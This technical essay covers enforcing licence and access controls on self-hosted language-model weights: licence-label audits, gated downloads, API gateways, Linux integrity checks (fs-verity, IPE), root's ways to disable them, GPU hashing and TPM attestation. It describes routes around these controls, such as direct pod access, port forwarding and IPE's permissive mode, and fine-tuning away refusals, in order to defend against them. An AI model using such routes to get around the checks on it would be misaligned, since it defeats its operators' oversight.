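The employee's variant could easily be one of these. If the original model forbids commercial use but the person who adapted it chose "apache-2.0", a gate that reads only that label will accept it. A better gate would follow the links back through each parent model and apply the strictest terms it finds. But fewer than a third of Hugging Face models name a parent. For the rest, the gate can't distinguish a model trained from scratch from one whose author left the field blank.

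A licence gate also has to handle labels it doesn't recognise. When researchers at Queen's University in Canada sorted the licence labels of about 605,000 models in 2025, they classed 13.5% as "unknown". A gate that lets unknown labels through would leave the licences of roughly one in seven labelled models unchecked. If it refuses them all, engineers will ask for exceptions, some of them for models with acceptable custom licences. Having a lawyer review each of these models' licences once and storing the decision with the model's hash avoids repeating the work and protects the company if the publisher later changes the label.

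### How often licence terms disappear

The 605,000 labels come from the largest audit of this problem so far. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected metadata on 1.6 million models and 364,917 datasets. To find software that uses these models, they searched Python files on GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, for the names of the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes". They then parsed the code for commands that load or run a model, which excluded files that only mention one in a comment. This left 6,999 models and 136,375 code repositories, and they used a scanner to identify the licences in each repository.

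They counted 128,568 of the 362,424 links between a model and an application (35.5%) as licence violations. In nearly all of these, a model with restrictions appeared in an application under a permissive licence. The largest group, 109,214 links, involved licences written for machine learning, which often restrict how people may use a model.

Fewer than a third of these applications may actually break the law, because an application's code and the model it loads are separate works. A developer can publish the code under the MIT licence while the model stays under its own terms. Jewitt and colleagues found that machine-learning licences commonly require an application to include the original terms, even if its own code is under a different licence. A repository with an MIT licence for the code and a copy of the model's licence beside it could therefore comply. The scanner found almost four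 licences per repository on average, and if the audit compared each one with the model's licence, it might have counted even a repository like this as a violation.

Few developers seem to include the model's terms. Only 995 of the 513,561 licences that the scanner found in repositories were machine-learning licences. But some applications may not need to include the terms. A program that downloads the model from Hugging Face when it starts contains no copy of the weights, and the user gets both the weights and the terms from the publisher. Each licence's wording determines whether the developer must also repeat those terms.

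The count also depends heavily on the rules for deciding which licences conflict. Jewitt and colleagues applied two older sets of rules to the same kind of link and got rates of 3.2% with the European Union's rules and 1.1% with those from an earlier study. They attribute the gap to the fact that the older rules don't cover machine-learning licences, which is a fair criticism. But if all 109,214 links from machine-learning licences to permissive ones were compliant, the rate would fall from 35.5% to 5.3%. The 35.5% figure is best read as the share of links that deserve a closer look.

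Jewitt and colleagues also built a prototype rule engine, LicenseRec, that suggests a licence for the application that is compatible with the model's. It found at least one for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. LicenseRec does not make anyone include the missing terms or stop a forbidden use. If the only compatible licence forbids commercial use, a company that sells the application needs a different model.

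The hypothetical company doesn't publish its code, so compatibility hardly matters to it. It needs to know whether it may use the model commercially, and it relies on the label to find out.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, from the same group, examines whether works labelled with permissive licences include the text those licences require. The MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD licences let people do almost anything with a work, but anyone who passes it on must include the licence text and copyright notice. The audit covered 124,278 supply chains, each running from a dataset to a model to an application. For the main test, the researchers used only the chains in which all three were labelled with one of these licences, and scanned their files for the required text.

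| | Number labelled permissive | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

The widely quoted figure that 95.8% of models lack the required licence text therefore refers to these 4,077 models, not to Hugging Face as a whole. Large publishers did no better, with only seven of 462 datasets and models from the 15 most-followed verified organisations in the sample having both the text and a notice. The researchers checked only files whose names suggested licence information, but this found 93.6% of what a full scan would have found, so the search method does not explain most of the shortfall.

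The difference between models and applications probably has to do with the two websites. GitHub's users expect a LICENSE file in every project, while Hugging Face asks publishers to fill in a field.

How much this matters to the company is less clear. The researchers argue that without the text and notice, reuse may fall outside the licence and become ordinary copyright infringement, though they stress that they are not lawyers. The conditions they describe apply to distributing a work, and a company that runs a model on its own machines and sends customers only the answers is probably not distributing it. A publisher that labelled a model "MIT" would also be in an awkward position if it sued someone for relying on that label. The greater risk is that whoever applied the label had no right to grant the licence, which a complete licence file in the same repository would not reveal.

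A gate that required the full licence text would reject about 96% of the permissively labelled models in this sample. The company could add the text of a standard licence to its own copy of the model, since that text is public. It can't add a missing copyright notice, because it may not know who owns the rights.

The researchers traced the few models that had both text and notice to 2,104 applications, of which 121 (5.75%) had kept the notice. As in the earlier audit, some of the others may only download the model. But the result supports the suspicion that developers rarely pass on a model's terms, even when publishers provide them properly.

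### Gated downloads end at the first copy

Publishers who want more than a licence label can gate a model on Hugging Face, so that only logged-in users who meet certain conditions can download it. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), users often only have to share their username and email address with the publisher, but some publishers also require further details or agreement to specific terms. Publishers can also approve accounts one by one. When a user requests the files, their download tool sends a secret token that identifies the account, and Hugging Face either serves the files or refuses the request.

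At the hub, this check is mandatory for anyone without an approved account.

The check no longer applies once somebody has a copy. When one employee at the hypothetical company accepts the terms and puts the model in the internal registry, colleagues can deploy it without seeing the terms, because loading the weights involves no identity check. The employee could also upload the weights elsewhere, perhaps in breach of the terms, and people who download that copy will not have agreed to the terms. The publisher can later withdraw the employee's approval, but this prevents only new downloads from the hub.

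Sometimes a model's licence allows people to share copies without the developers' access checks. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a set of open models released under the Apache 2.0 licence, with a gated download that records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy. Apache 2.0 allows anyone to redistribute the weights, so someone could publish an ungated copy without breaching the licence, and its users would never see the policy. The developers do not claim that their arrangements are legally sufficient.

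Removing a model from the hub also has no effect on copies that people have already downloaded. In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a model on more than 130 million posts from a notorious section of the message board 4chan and used it to post there more than 30,000 times. He also put the model on Hugging Face. According to *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024), the company had no content policy for such a case. Its chief executive first suggested that the model could stay, with more warnings and without the one-click tools for running it. Staff later blocked access completely, but people had already downloaded copies.

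*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes stricter gates for the most capable models, which only researchers with verified credentials could download. This would reduce the number of copies downloaded from the publisher and make each one easier to trace. It would still rely on every approved researcher to keep the files safe, because one leak is enough to get around the restriction. To keep control after the download, a publisher would have to encrypt the weights and withhold the key from unapproved machines, which requires special hardware.

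### Hosted models: the provider can say no every time

A provider that runs a model on its own servers does not have to hand over the weights. Customers send their requests to those servers, so the provider can check every request and refuse further ones if a customer breaks the terms. Contractor and colleagues noted in 2022 that a licensor offering software as a cloud service can cut off access, while others have to rely on the threat of legal action.

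Ansari examined how the large providers enforce licence terms and access rules, using their documentation from May 2026. OpenAI has six usage tiers, and customers move up by spending between $5 and $1,000. Business customers can also limit access to particular network addresses. Anthropic allows 50 requests a minute in its lowest tier and 4,000 in its highest, and its usage policy describes how it can slow down, suspend or terminate a customer's access. Google requires customers to consent explicitly to extra terms before using certain advanced models.

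These controls bind the customer because the customer can't reach the model any other way. They also survive changes to the model itself. Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on new examples, can often stop it from refusing harmful requests. But Ansari notes that a separate filter, a rate limit or the power to suspend an account keeps working, unless the person who fine-tuned the model also controls the platform.

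A provider can't enforce every licence term. It can count a customer's requests and look for suspicious ones, but it usually doesn't know how many people use the product the customer has built, and it won't see what happens to the answers. A banned customer can also try to open another account under a different name.

Ansari judges 13 of his 20 mechanisms adequate against users with few resources, six against moderately capable users, and three against users with the resources of a state. The other 17 are inadequate against a state mostly because it can run the model on its own machines, beyond the provider's filters and account controls.

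When weights are openly published, however, bypassing the provider doesn't require the resources of a state. The hypothetical company can do it with a few rented machines, since a 140 GB model fits on a handful of GPUs. Ansari acknowledges that his ratings cover large commercial providers and that local use is a gap in their coverage. The models in this pipeline are normally used locally.

### How a gateway enforces the access rule

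A company that runs its own model takes over the provider's job. In the example, the gateway in front of vLLM does it. For each request, it goes through these steps:

1. It identifies the caller. The caller's program sends a token, usually one that the company's login service has signed, and the gateway verifies the signature and the expiry date.
2. It consults the policy, which may say that members of the group "support" can use this model.
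3. It forwards the request to vLLM or refuses it, and records the decision.

A mistake in the first step undermines the other two. If the support team's software uses one shared key for everybody, the gateway can identify only the software. Anyone who can open that software, or copy the key from its settings, then counts as a member of the team. The gateway also has to discard any identity that callers supply themselves. Many gateways pass the verified name to the server in an extra line of the request, and callers who can add that line can claim to be anyone.

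Group membership changes as well. Suppose an employee leaves the support team at noon with a token that records their group and remains valid for eight hours. A gateway that checks only the token will accept their requests until the evening. It could check every request with the login service, but then it has to fail open or closed whenever that service is down. Short-lived tokens are a reasonable compromise. If they last ten minutes, an employee keeps access for at most ten minutes after leaving the group.

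### The direct route around the gateway

The gateway checks only the requests that pass through it, so it falls short of Anderson's reference monitor, which must check every access. vLLM listens for requests at its own network address, and by default any pod in a Kubernetes cluster can connect to any other. An engineer on another team could therefore start a pod and send requests straight to vLLM, and the gateway would neither refuse nor record them.

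A network rule can close this route by letting vLLM's pod accept connections only from the gateway. In Kubernetes, such a rule is called a NetworkPolicy, and the cluster's network software has to enforce it. Some network software doesn't support these rules, in which case the cluster still accepts and lists the rule but blocks nothing. The company should therefore test the rule by trying to reach vLLM from a pod that shouldn't have access.

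Even a working network rule leaves gaps. Kubernetes always allows a node to connect to the pods that run on it, so anyone who can log in to vLLM's node can usually still reach the model. Engineers can also use a debugging feature called port forwarding, which carries traffic from their computer to a pod through the cluster's control system. This traffic typically arrives from the node, so the network rule doesn't stop it, and the company has to separately restrict who can use port forwarding.

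The company can also configure vLLM to require a key that only the gateway holds, so that reaching the address is no longer enough to use it. Requiring vLLM and the gateway to prove their identities to each other with certificates is safer still. An engineer with port-forwarding rights but no access to the key or certificate would then get an error. The administrator with root can still read the key from the machine, change the network rule or restart vLLM without the key requirement.

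The direct route is worst when the server is open to the whole internet. An engineer may give vLLM a public address for an afternoon's testing and forget to remove it, or start a model server on a rented machine whose firewall allows connections from anywhere. If the server doesn't require a key, any stranger who finds the address can use the company's GPUs for free. If it offers administrative commands, such as loading or deleting models, the stranger may be able to use those too.

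Researchers can scan the internet for servers like this, but their totals can be inaccurate because a machine whose address changes may appear twice, and some of the servers that answer are decoys set up to study attackers. Scans also miss servers that only a company's own staff can reach, which is where a curious colleague would look. The company can learn more by trying to reach its own service without a valid token, once from outside its network and once from an unrelated pod. Both attempts should fail.

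### Lawsuits, norms and technical limits

Neither gates nor gateways can enforce a ban on military use of openly published weights. People disagree about whether such a ban is still worth writing into a licence.

Contractor and colleagues think most large organisations will follow a licence's terms to avoid the risk of a lawsuit, because they have lawyers who review the licences of the software they use. On this view, the company's own staff are the main enforcers of the licence. The licence also gives the publisher grounds to sue for breach of contract or infringement of intellectual property, but Contractor and colleagues admit that the publisher first has to discover the violation and then be willing to go to court. They suggest that licences for uses that are hard to observe could require annual audits or regular reports.

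Courts have enforced comparable terms for ordinary software. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* cites a US case, Jacobsen v. Katzer, in which the court treated the conditions of an open-source licence as enforceable under copyright law. In 2024, a French appeal court ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay substantial damages for breaking a copyleft licence.

Chae and colleagues doubt the strength of model licences. Copyright protects works by human authors, and courts have not settled whether model weights qualify. US courts are also often reluctant to enforce an acceptable-use policy that users could have read through a link but never agreed to. A gated download helps because it records agreement. Combining the policy with Apache 2.0 weakens it further, because that licence grants broad rights and leaves little room for use restrictions. Chae and colleagues want publishers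 to put the policy into a licence designed for models.

*Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's open models ended up in military applications even though the licence forbade this, and concludes that legal terms offer little practical security once anyone can download the weights. It recommends assessing the risks before release and restricting who can download the most dangerous models.

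The Meta case, if the allegations are true, shows that a licence doesn't stop a military user who is prepared to ignore it. It provides little evidence about companies that read the clause and chose another model, because nobody would have reported those decisions. A licence probably restrains firms that a publisher can find and sue more than it restrains armies, criminals and anonymous users. A provider that hosts its model can block even an anonymous user.

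Chae and colleagues don't expect lawsuits to be enough either, so they would add consent screens at download, systems for users to report misuse, and the removal of models that people repeatedly misuse. These measures are mostly advisory for somebody who already has the files, though they may deter people who haven't thought about the terms.

Legal and technical enforcement also depend on each other. To win a case, a publisher has to show that the company agreed to the terms and then broke them. The hub's record of who clicked "agree" can help show agreement. Proving the breach may depend on the gateway's log of who used the model and how, which belongs to the company being sued if it hosts the model itself.

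## Enforcement by the operating system kernel

Most of the checks described so far run inside programs that somebody at the hypothetical company can edit, replace or start with different settings. The Linux kernel is harder to get around, because vLLM and every other program that might load the weights have to read files from disk through it. This is still true if an employee replaces vLLM with llama.cpp, or if a model's custom code opens files in its own way.

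Unlike `trust_remote_code`, a kernel check also doesn't depend on vLLM's developers remembering to apply it everywhere it's needed. The kernel's developers still have to put the check in all the right places, but their work then covers every program on the machine.

### Linux Security Modules

Linux runs such checks through a framework called Linux Security Modules. According to Zhang and colleagues, more than two decades ago many projects were adding stronger access control to Linux through separate patches, and the security community disagreed about which model was right. The kernel developers asked for a framework that would let each project load its own model as a module. SELinux and AppArmor, which enforce mandatory access control, are two such modules.

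The framework places hooks in the kernel's code, just before the kernel accesses an internal object such as a file or a running program. When vLLM asks to open a weights file, roughly the following happens:

1. The kernel finds the file and checks its ordinary permissions.
2. At the hook, the kernel passes the details of the request to the active security modules.
3. Each module applies its policy and returns a decision.
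4. If a module refuses, vLLM gets an error instead of the file.

The kernel could instead check requests as they arrive from programs, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this may duplicate kernel code and miss context needed for the decision. For example, a file name checked on arrival may refer to a different file by the time the kernel opens it.

The hook runs before a program can access the file, so it comes close to meeting Anderson's condition that a reference monitor run on every access. But a rule that lets vLLM open a file doesn't check whether the file has changed since the company approved it.

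### Four mechanisms for checking files

Linux can detect changed files using IMA, fs-verity and dm-verity, which compute hashes. IPE uses results from fs-verity and dm-verity to decide which code may run.

| Mechanism | Input | Decision | When | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) | A policy that selects files, and their hashes; for appraisal, also a signature stored with each file | Measuring only records the hash; appraisal allows or refuses access | When a program accesses the file | Files that the policy doesn't select |
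| fs-verity | One read-only file and its tree of hashes | Whether each block of the file matches the tree | When the kernel reads the block from disk | Files without a tree; who approved the file |
| dm-verity | A whole read-only disk or partition and its tree of hashes | Whether each block of the disk matches the tree | When the kernel reads the block from disk | Writable disks; who approved the contents |
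| Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE) | A policy, and facts such as a file's fs-verity digest or its disk's dm-verity signature | Whether code may run | When a program starts or loads code into memory | Generated code, most scripts, attacks on the kernel, malicious developers with a signing key |

When IMA measures a file, it computes the file's hash and logs it with the file's path. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains that in a protected virtual machine, IMA also adds each entry to an append-only register isolated from both the machine's operating system and the host's software. If someone later deletes a line from the log, the log no longer matches the register.

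Measurement records a file's hash in a log but doesn't block access to the file. If the employee loads the wrong model, it starts normally, and the recorded hash is useful only if another machine or person examines the log. Appraisal blocks access unless the file has a valid signature that matches its contents. The file system stores the signature with the file, in a small field called an extended attribute.

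IMA traditionally hashes the whole file before a program can use it, which would delay the start of a 140 GB model on a slow disk. A malicious disk could also return the correct data for the hash and altered data when the program reads the file again. This attack is more plausible in a rented data centre, where the disk may be a network service that another company runs.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)* describes the IPE developers' third objection to IMA. They wanted to protect certain data files as well as programs, and IMA's policy identified those files by their security labels. An attacker who moved an unencrypted disk to another computer could wipe the labels, leaving IMA unable to identify which files to check. The developers chose dm-verity instead because its hashes also cover the labels, and one signature covers the whole disk.

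To use dm-verity, the company could build a read-only disk image containing the approved model, sign the image's root hash (the hash at the top of the tree) and attach the image to each node. Every new version of the model would need a new image. fs-verity suits files that have to stay on a writable disk because the company updates them separately.

A typical IPE policy might refuse to run any code by default but allow code from disk images with a valid dm-verity signature. IPE doesn't compute hashes itself. The Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)*, a companion guide for administrators, describes a default enforcing mode and a permissive mode that only logs violations. When IPE refuses something, it logs the rule responsible, which makes a faulty policy easier to repair.

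### How fs-verity checks a 140 GB file

The Linux kernel documentation page *fs-verity* lists three file systems that support the mechanism: ext4, f2fs and btrfs. To protect a file, a program asks the kernel to build a Merkle tree for it, a tree of hashes with a single root. The kernel splits the file into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so 128 of them fit into a block of that size. The kernel then hashes these blocks of hashes and repeats this until only one block is left.

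For simplicity, suppose all the company's weights are in one file:

| Level | Hashes | 4 KiB blocks that hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34,179,688 (one for each block of the file) | 267,029 |
| 2 | 267,029 | 2,087 |
| 3 | 2,087 | 17 |
| 4 | 17 | 1 |

The hash of the last block is the root hash. The tree has 269,134 blocks and takes up about 1.1 GB, or 0.8% of the size of the weights.

The root hash alone can be ambiguous, because a large file has the same root hash as a small file that consists of the large file's last hash block. The kernel therefore hashes the root hash together with the file's size and a few other details, and the result is the file's fs-verity digest.

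If someone bypasses the file system and changes one weight directly on the disk, the kernel detects the change when vLLM reads that part of the file. It fetches the 4 KiB block and hashes it, and the hash doesn't match the tree. An ordinary read then fails with an input/output error, according to *fsverity.rst* in Debian's copy of the kernel 6.17 documentation. If vLLM has mapped the file into its memory, as loaders of safetensors files often do, the kernel sends it a signal that normally ends the program. In both cases the altered block never reaches vLLM. The other 34 million blocks are still readable, so vLLM may have loaded most of the model before it fails.

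The attacker could also replace the block's hash in the tree, but then the hash block wouldn't match the level above. To hide one altered weight, they would have to rewrite a block on each of the four levels, which would change the root hash and the digest. fs-verity would accept the new tree because it only checks that the file and its tree match, so a trusted program has to compare the digest with the one the company approved.

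To verify a block, the kernel goes up the hash tree only until it reaches a hash block it has already verified. When a program reads a file from beginning to end, the nearest hash block has already been verified 127 times out of 128. Reading blocks in random order is slower. Model loaders mostly read long stretches of data, so verification should slow them only modestly, though the documentation includes no timings for files of this size.

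Retrieving the digest takes the same short time for any file, because the kernel has already stored the result. But building the tree requires reading the whole file once, and Debian notes that a copy of the file loses its protection. The kernel also can't accept a prebuilt tree. KServe downloads the model again for every replica, so each replica would need a new tree.

The documentation's main example is Android app packages, which contain translations and other material that a phone may never use. Checking them block by block avoids reading the unused parts. This helps less with a language model because vLLM normally reads all the weights at start-up.

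The more useful feature for the company is that the kernel blocks all writes to a protected file, even if the file's permissions would allow them. This would help with KServe's shared folder, where another container can alter the weights after the download helper has checked them. But someone with the right permissions can still delete or rename the file and put another in its place. The program that loads the weights therefore has to open the file, then request the digest of that open file, and refuse the file if its digest isn't approved.

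This check can't use publishers' signatures directly, because an fs-verity digest differs from an ordinary hash of the same file. The company could verify the publisher's signature in its internal registry, compute the fs-verity digest there and add it to a list of approved digests.

fs-verity can also check a signature itself whenever a program opens the file, but the documentation advises great care with this feature. The kernel doesn't require any file to have fs-verity protection, so an attacker can substitute an unprotected file unless another check catches it. The feature also accepts the same keys for every protected file on the machine, so the company couldn't trust one key only for models and another only for programs.

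### Why a rule about programs doesn't cover weights

The employee with the non-commercial variant can load it without running an unapproved program, because an approved copy of Python runs an approved copy of vLLM, which opens the 140 GB of weights. According to the Linux kernel documentation, IPE targets tampering with executable code, so a policy that allows only signed code would not block this model. It would also allow the outsider's altered weights, even though they determine what the support team reads.

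Requiring verification for every file that a program reads would break the machine. Linux kernel documentation gives the example of a program adding lines to a log, which nobody can sign in advance because it keeps changing. The kernel therefore needs a way to select which reads to verify. The developers' page illustrates this with a rule that blocks reads of an unverified file if it has the label "critical". The rule is only a design example, and the company's version of IPE may not support it. IMA appraisal can make this kind of selection.

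Labelling the approved weights prevents vLLM from using them if somebody has altered them, but the employee could still save different weights in an unlabelled folder and start vLLM with that folder's path. The company therefore also has to restrict where vLLM can read models from. It could use an SELinux policy to confine vLLM to one folder and mount the signed dm-verity image there. The image should also include the prompt templates and settings. The restriction has to apply to every container on the node, or the employee could run a second copy of vLLM without it.

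Scripts cause a similar problem. Python reads a script as text, so IPE's rule about running code applies to Python but not to the script. Linux now has a feature that lets an interpreter like Python have the kernel check a script before running it, but the interpreter's developers have to add support for it. Without that support, IPE wouldn't detect that an engineer had edited vLLM's Python files to remove a check. It also wouldn't detect a model's custom Python code or the instructions in a pickle file. Putting vLLM's own files on a dm-verity image would prevent the edit, as long as the engineer couldn't make Python load another copy.

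IPE can also block legitimate code. vLLM has a compiled mode that generates code while the service starts, and IPE can't verify code that doesn't come from a protected file. A strict policy would block this code from running on the main processor, so the company might have to relax the policy or give up some of vLLM's speed. GPU programs are a different case because the main processor passes them to the GPU instead of running them.

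Containers don't change this much, because all the containers on a node share one kernel, and only one IPE policy can be active at a time. Suppliers usually sign software packages but not the individual files inside them, so an ordinary vLLM image would probably fail a strict policy until the company moved the image's files to a signed, read-only volume. Verifying the image's digest during the download doesn't help, because IPE checks for protection on the unpacked files or the disk that holds them.

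An adapter is another data file, and vLLM can load one while running if the company enables this feature. A new adapter can change the answers without changing the main model's digest, so the restriction on reading has to cover adapters too. The kernel also has no record of which combinations of model and adapter the company has approved. If a loader streams weights over the network directly into memory, it never opens a file, so none of the four mechanisms checks the weights.

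These difficulties limit which machines the company could protect this way. IPE's developers recommend it for devices with a fixed purpose, such as a network firewall, where the owner supplies all the software and settings. A node that serves one model from one image is fairly similar. A shared Kubernetes node that runs whatever the company's teams submit is much less suitable, and according to its documentation, IPE is a long way from ready for general-purpose computers.

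### Who can still turn the checks off

The checks bind an ordinary process, but root has several ways to weaken them:

| What root might try | Obstacle | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Load an IPE policy that allows everything | The kernel accepts only signed policies | Anyone with an accepted signing key |
| Return to an old, weaker IPE policy | The kernel checks the version number | The version resets to 0.0.0 when the machine restarts |
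| Switch IPE to permissive mode | A separate access control policy can deny root this right | The switch doesn't require a signature |
| Put code into the running kernel | Kernel lockdown | Flaws in the kernel |
| Start a different kernel, or change its settings | Verified boot | Settings without a signature; whoever controls the boot keys |

Signed policies prevent an administrator from writing a new IPE policy alone, as long as someone else holds the signing key. But the version check does not stop an administrator from restarting the machine and loading an older policy whose signature is still valid. If the company replaced version 3 of its policy with version 4 because version 3 allowed a dangerous program, an administrator could bring version 3 back this way. IPE's developers advise loading the current policy as soon as possible after a restart to make this harder.

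The permissive mode is a bigger gap because an administrator can turn it on through a control file or a start-up setting without changing the signed policy. IPE records the change made through the control file, and the documentation's sample log includes an entry for root doing this from a command line. The company could send the log to another machine that the administrator doesn't control, so that the entry survives. It could also use SELinux to deny the administrator permission to change IPE's mode, but then it would have to protect the SELinux policy from the same administrator.

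fs-verity's built-in signatures have a similar weakness. Root can add certificates to the list of keys that the kernel trusts for them, and could then sign altered weights with a new key. Comparing the digest with a fixed, approved value avoids this problem, provided that root can't edit the approved value.

Kernel lockdown limits what root can do to the running kernel. It blocks unsigned kernel modules, direct changes to the kernel's memory and switches to an unsigned kernel without a full restart. Without lockdown, root could load a module that disables any of these checks. But lockdown protects the kernel's code, not all of its settings, so it presumably doesn't stop root from using IPE's mode switch.

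Verified boot extends this protection to startup. The firmware, the software built into the machine, checks the signature on the boot loader, and the boot loader checks the kernel. The kernel can then use dm-verity to check the system disk. If an attacker has replaced one of these parts, the machine does not start it.

Verified boot also has to cover the kernel's start-up settings, since one of them can put IPE into permissive mode. Many Linux systems sign the kernel but keep these settings in a file that root can edit. Bundling the kernel and its settings into one signed file closes this gap.

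IPE's policy is also missing at first, because the kernel shouldn't read policy files from the disk. A company can solve this by building into the kernel a minimal policy that trusts only the first set of start-up files. Those files then load the full policy before the main system starts. Without the built-in policy, IPE does nothing until someone loads and activates one.

Even with all these protections, an attacker may find a flaw in the kernel. Debian counts about 26.7 million lines of C in its kernel package. Each machine uses only part of this code, since much of it supports hardware the machine doesn't have. But Anderson rejected a far smaller supervisor as too large to test exhaustively. The kernel is therefore not a reference monitor in Anderson's sense, though it is a much better place for a check than vLLM.

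The owner of the hardware can replace the keys that verified boot relies on, or connect the disk to another machine. dm-verity detects altered blocks when the disk returns them, unless the owner has also replaced the kernel that does the checking.

### From the verified file to GPU memory

After vLLM reads the weights, it copies them into the GPUs' memory. fs-verity has finished checking them by then, so someone who can alter vLLM's memory can change the weights before they reach the GPUs. This is another time-of-check to time-of-use gap, and it matters most when an attacker has root access, because root can usually modify other programs' memory.

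Some fast loaders use NVIDIA's GPUDirect, which can bypass the main processor and move weights from storage straight into GPU memory. But fs-verity checks data as it passes through the kernel's file cache, so the kernel disables direct reads for protected files and reads them through the cache instead. A company that needs GPUDirect's speed would have to check the weights after they reach GPU memory.

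Gan and Ghodsi built Sentry to do this. It divides the weights in GPU memory into blocks of 8,192 bytes, and thousands of GPU threads hash the blocks in parallel and combine the results into a tree. PyTorch makes this difficult because it scatters a model's layers across the GPU's memory. Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways to handle this and measured the extra memory each needed for GPT2-XL, the largest model they tested. The last column scales their figures to the company's model.

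| Method | How it works | Extra memory, GPT2-XL | Extra memory, 140 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalesced | Copies all layers into one continuous area, then hashes it | 8.6 GB | 140 GB |
| Per-layer | Hashes each layer separately, then combines the hashes | 54 MB | about 0.9 GB |
| In-place | Uses a lookup table to hash all layers where they are | 54 MB | about 0.9 GB |

The coalesced method would double the memory the company needs for its weights, which rules it out for most large models. Per-layer hashing shows which layer has changed, but it is usually the slowest of the three. In-place hashing was the fastest in most tests.

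With in-place hashing, Sentry was 11 to 269 times as fast as an ordinary processor running the same hash function, depending largely on which function was used. The highest figure is for SHA3, a newer hash function. For SHA-256, the largest speed-up was 52.4 times, on an NVIDIA A100. This is smaller partly because modern processors have special instructions that already make SHA-256 fast.

These speeds could make repeated checks practical. If the 269-fold speed-up applies to the slowest hash that Gan and Ghodsi timed, which took 26 seconds, the GPU needed about a tenth of a second. Hashing 140 GB at that rate would take roughly two seconds, so an hourly check would use less than 0.1% of the GPUs' time. The estimate is rough because the company's model is many times larger than GPT2-XL and has to be spread over several GPUs.

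It would also be harder to decide what the hash should be. vLLM often merges arrays of weights or splits them between GPUs as it loads them, so the bytes in GPU memory can differ from those in the file. The company would have to record the expected hash for each arrangement of GPUs it uses, or check the weights before vLLM rearranges them, though in that case someone could still alter them during the rearrangement.

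*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, from Intel Labs, proposes a similar system that would work with GPUs from different manufacturers. It claims to cut the time to verify a typical 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. This is plausible, since the paper puts the connection between main memory and the GPU at 32 GB per second, so the transfer alone would take about three seconds. The paper also claims a time of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which is hard to believe without detailed timings, because Sentry takes more than ten milliseconds per gigabyte at the speed estimated above.

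The paper's sample code also leaves open the gap the design is supposed to close. It reads the model file, hashes the contents on the GPU and then reads the file again to load the model. Someone could replace the file between the two reads, so the model that runs might not be the one that passed the check. A safer loader would hash the copy that the GPU will use.

Neither system yet constrains an administrator with root access. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the person running the check is honest, and the Intel paper lists tamper-proof verification among the features that depend on future hardware support. In both designs, software on the main processor starts the check, so the administrator could modify that software to report a match without hashing anything.

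## Hardware roots of trust, attestation and key release

An administrator with root access can make almost any program on a node report that its checks passed. To catch this, the company in the example needs evidence from a part of the machine that root cannot rewrite. Many servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with its own registers and secret keys, that can serve this purpose. The TPM is a root of trust, meaning the company assumes it works correctly and bases its other guarantees on that assumption.

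### Measured boot

Verified boot prevents any component with a bad signature from starting. Measured boot starts every component but records its hash first. The firmware hashes the boot loader, sends that hash (the measurement) to the TPM, and then runs the boot loader. The boot loader does the same with the kernel.

Software cannot write a value of its choice into the registers that hold these records, called Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). It can only add a measurement to what is already there:

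PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ measurement)

A boot register in the TPM typically starts at zero when the machine powers up. After a boot loader b and a kernel k have been measured, the register contains H(H(0 ‖ b) ‖ k), where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and ‖ joins two values end to end. Measuring the same parts in another order would give a different value. The machine also keeps a log of the measurements, which anyone can use to recompute the register's value and see which parts went into it.

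Suppose an administrator installs a kernel that hides changes to vLLM. The boot loader measures this kernel before running it, so the evidence is already in the register when the kernel starts. To erase it, the kernel would have to find a further measurement that returns the register to the approved value, which would take about 2^256 guesses with SHA-256. The administrator could instead alter the boot loader to report a false hash for the kernel, but the firmware records the altered boot loader's hash before running it. No earlier program can measure the first piece of firmware, so the company has to trust it.

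Like IMA's measurements, these measurements block nothing, so the machine with the altered kernel still starts and serves the model. Enforcement requires withholding something the machine needs until the measurements match the expected values. A TPM can do this locally with the key to an encrypted disk. The company can do it over the network with a password, a certificate or the key to an encrypted model.

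### How another computer checks the measurements

To withhold something over the network, the company needs the machine's measurements in a form that the machine's administrator can't forge. This is attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, divides the work among five roles:

| Role | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence of its own state | The node that runs vLLM |
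| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware and its signing keys | The manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The team that builds the company's machine images |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence | A server outside the cluster |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The server that holds the model's key |

A typical exchange has four steps:

1. The verifier sends the node a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
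2. The node's TPM signs the register values together with the nonce, using a key that software can't extract.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the register values with the reference values.
4. The relying party receives the result and decides what to do.

Without the nonce, an administrator could save a good report on Monday, change the kernel on Tuesday and send Monday's report again. The nonce proves that the TPM signed the report after the verifier asked for it, but the machine's state may change a minute later.

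*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* includes a small test of these steps. Fresh evidence from a machine in its approved state passed. Evidence with a different measurement for the model failed, and so did an old report sent in answer to a new nonce. When the signed report also covered the hash of an AI agent's recorded action, replacing that record with a forged one made the check fail. The test used a TPM emulated in software and a made-up value in place of a real model's hash, so it shows that the protocol's steps work together but provides no evidence about the security of actual chips.

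### Confidential virtual machines and GPUs

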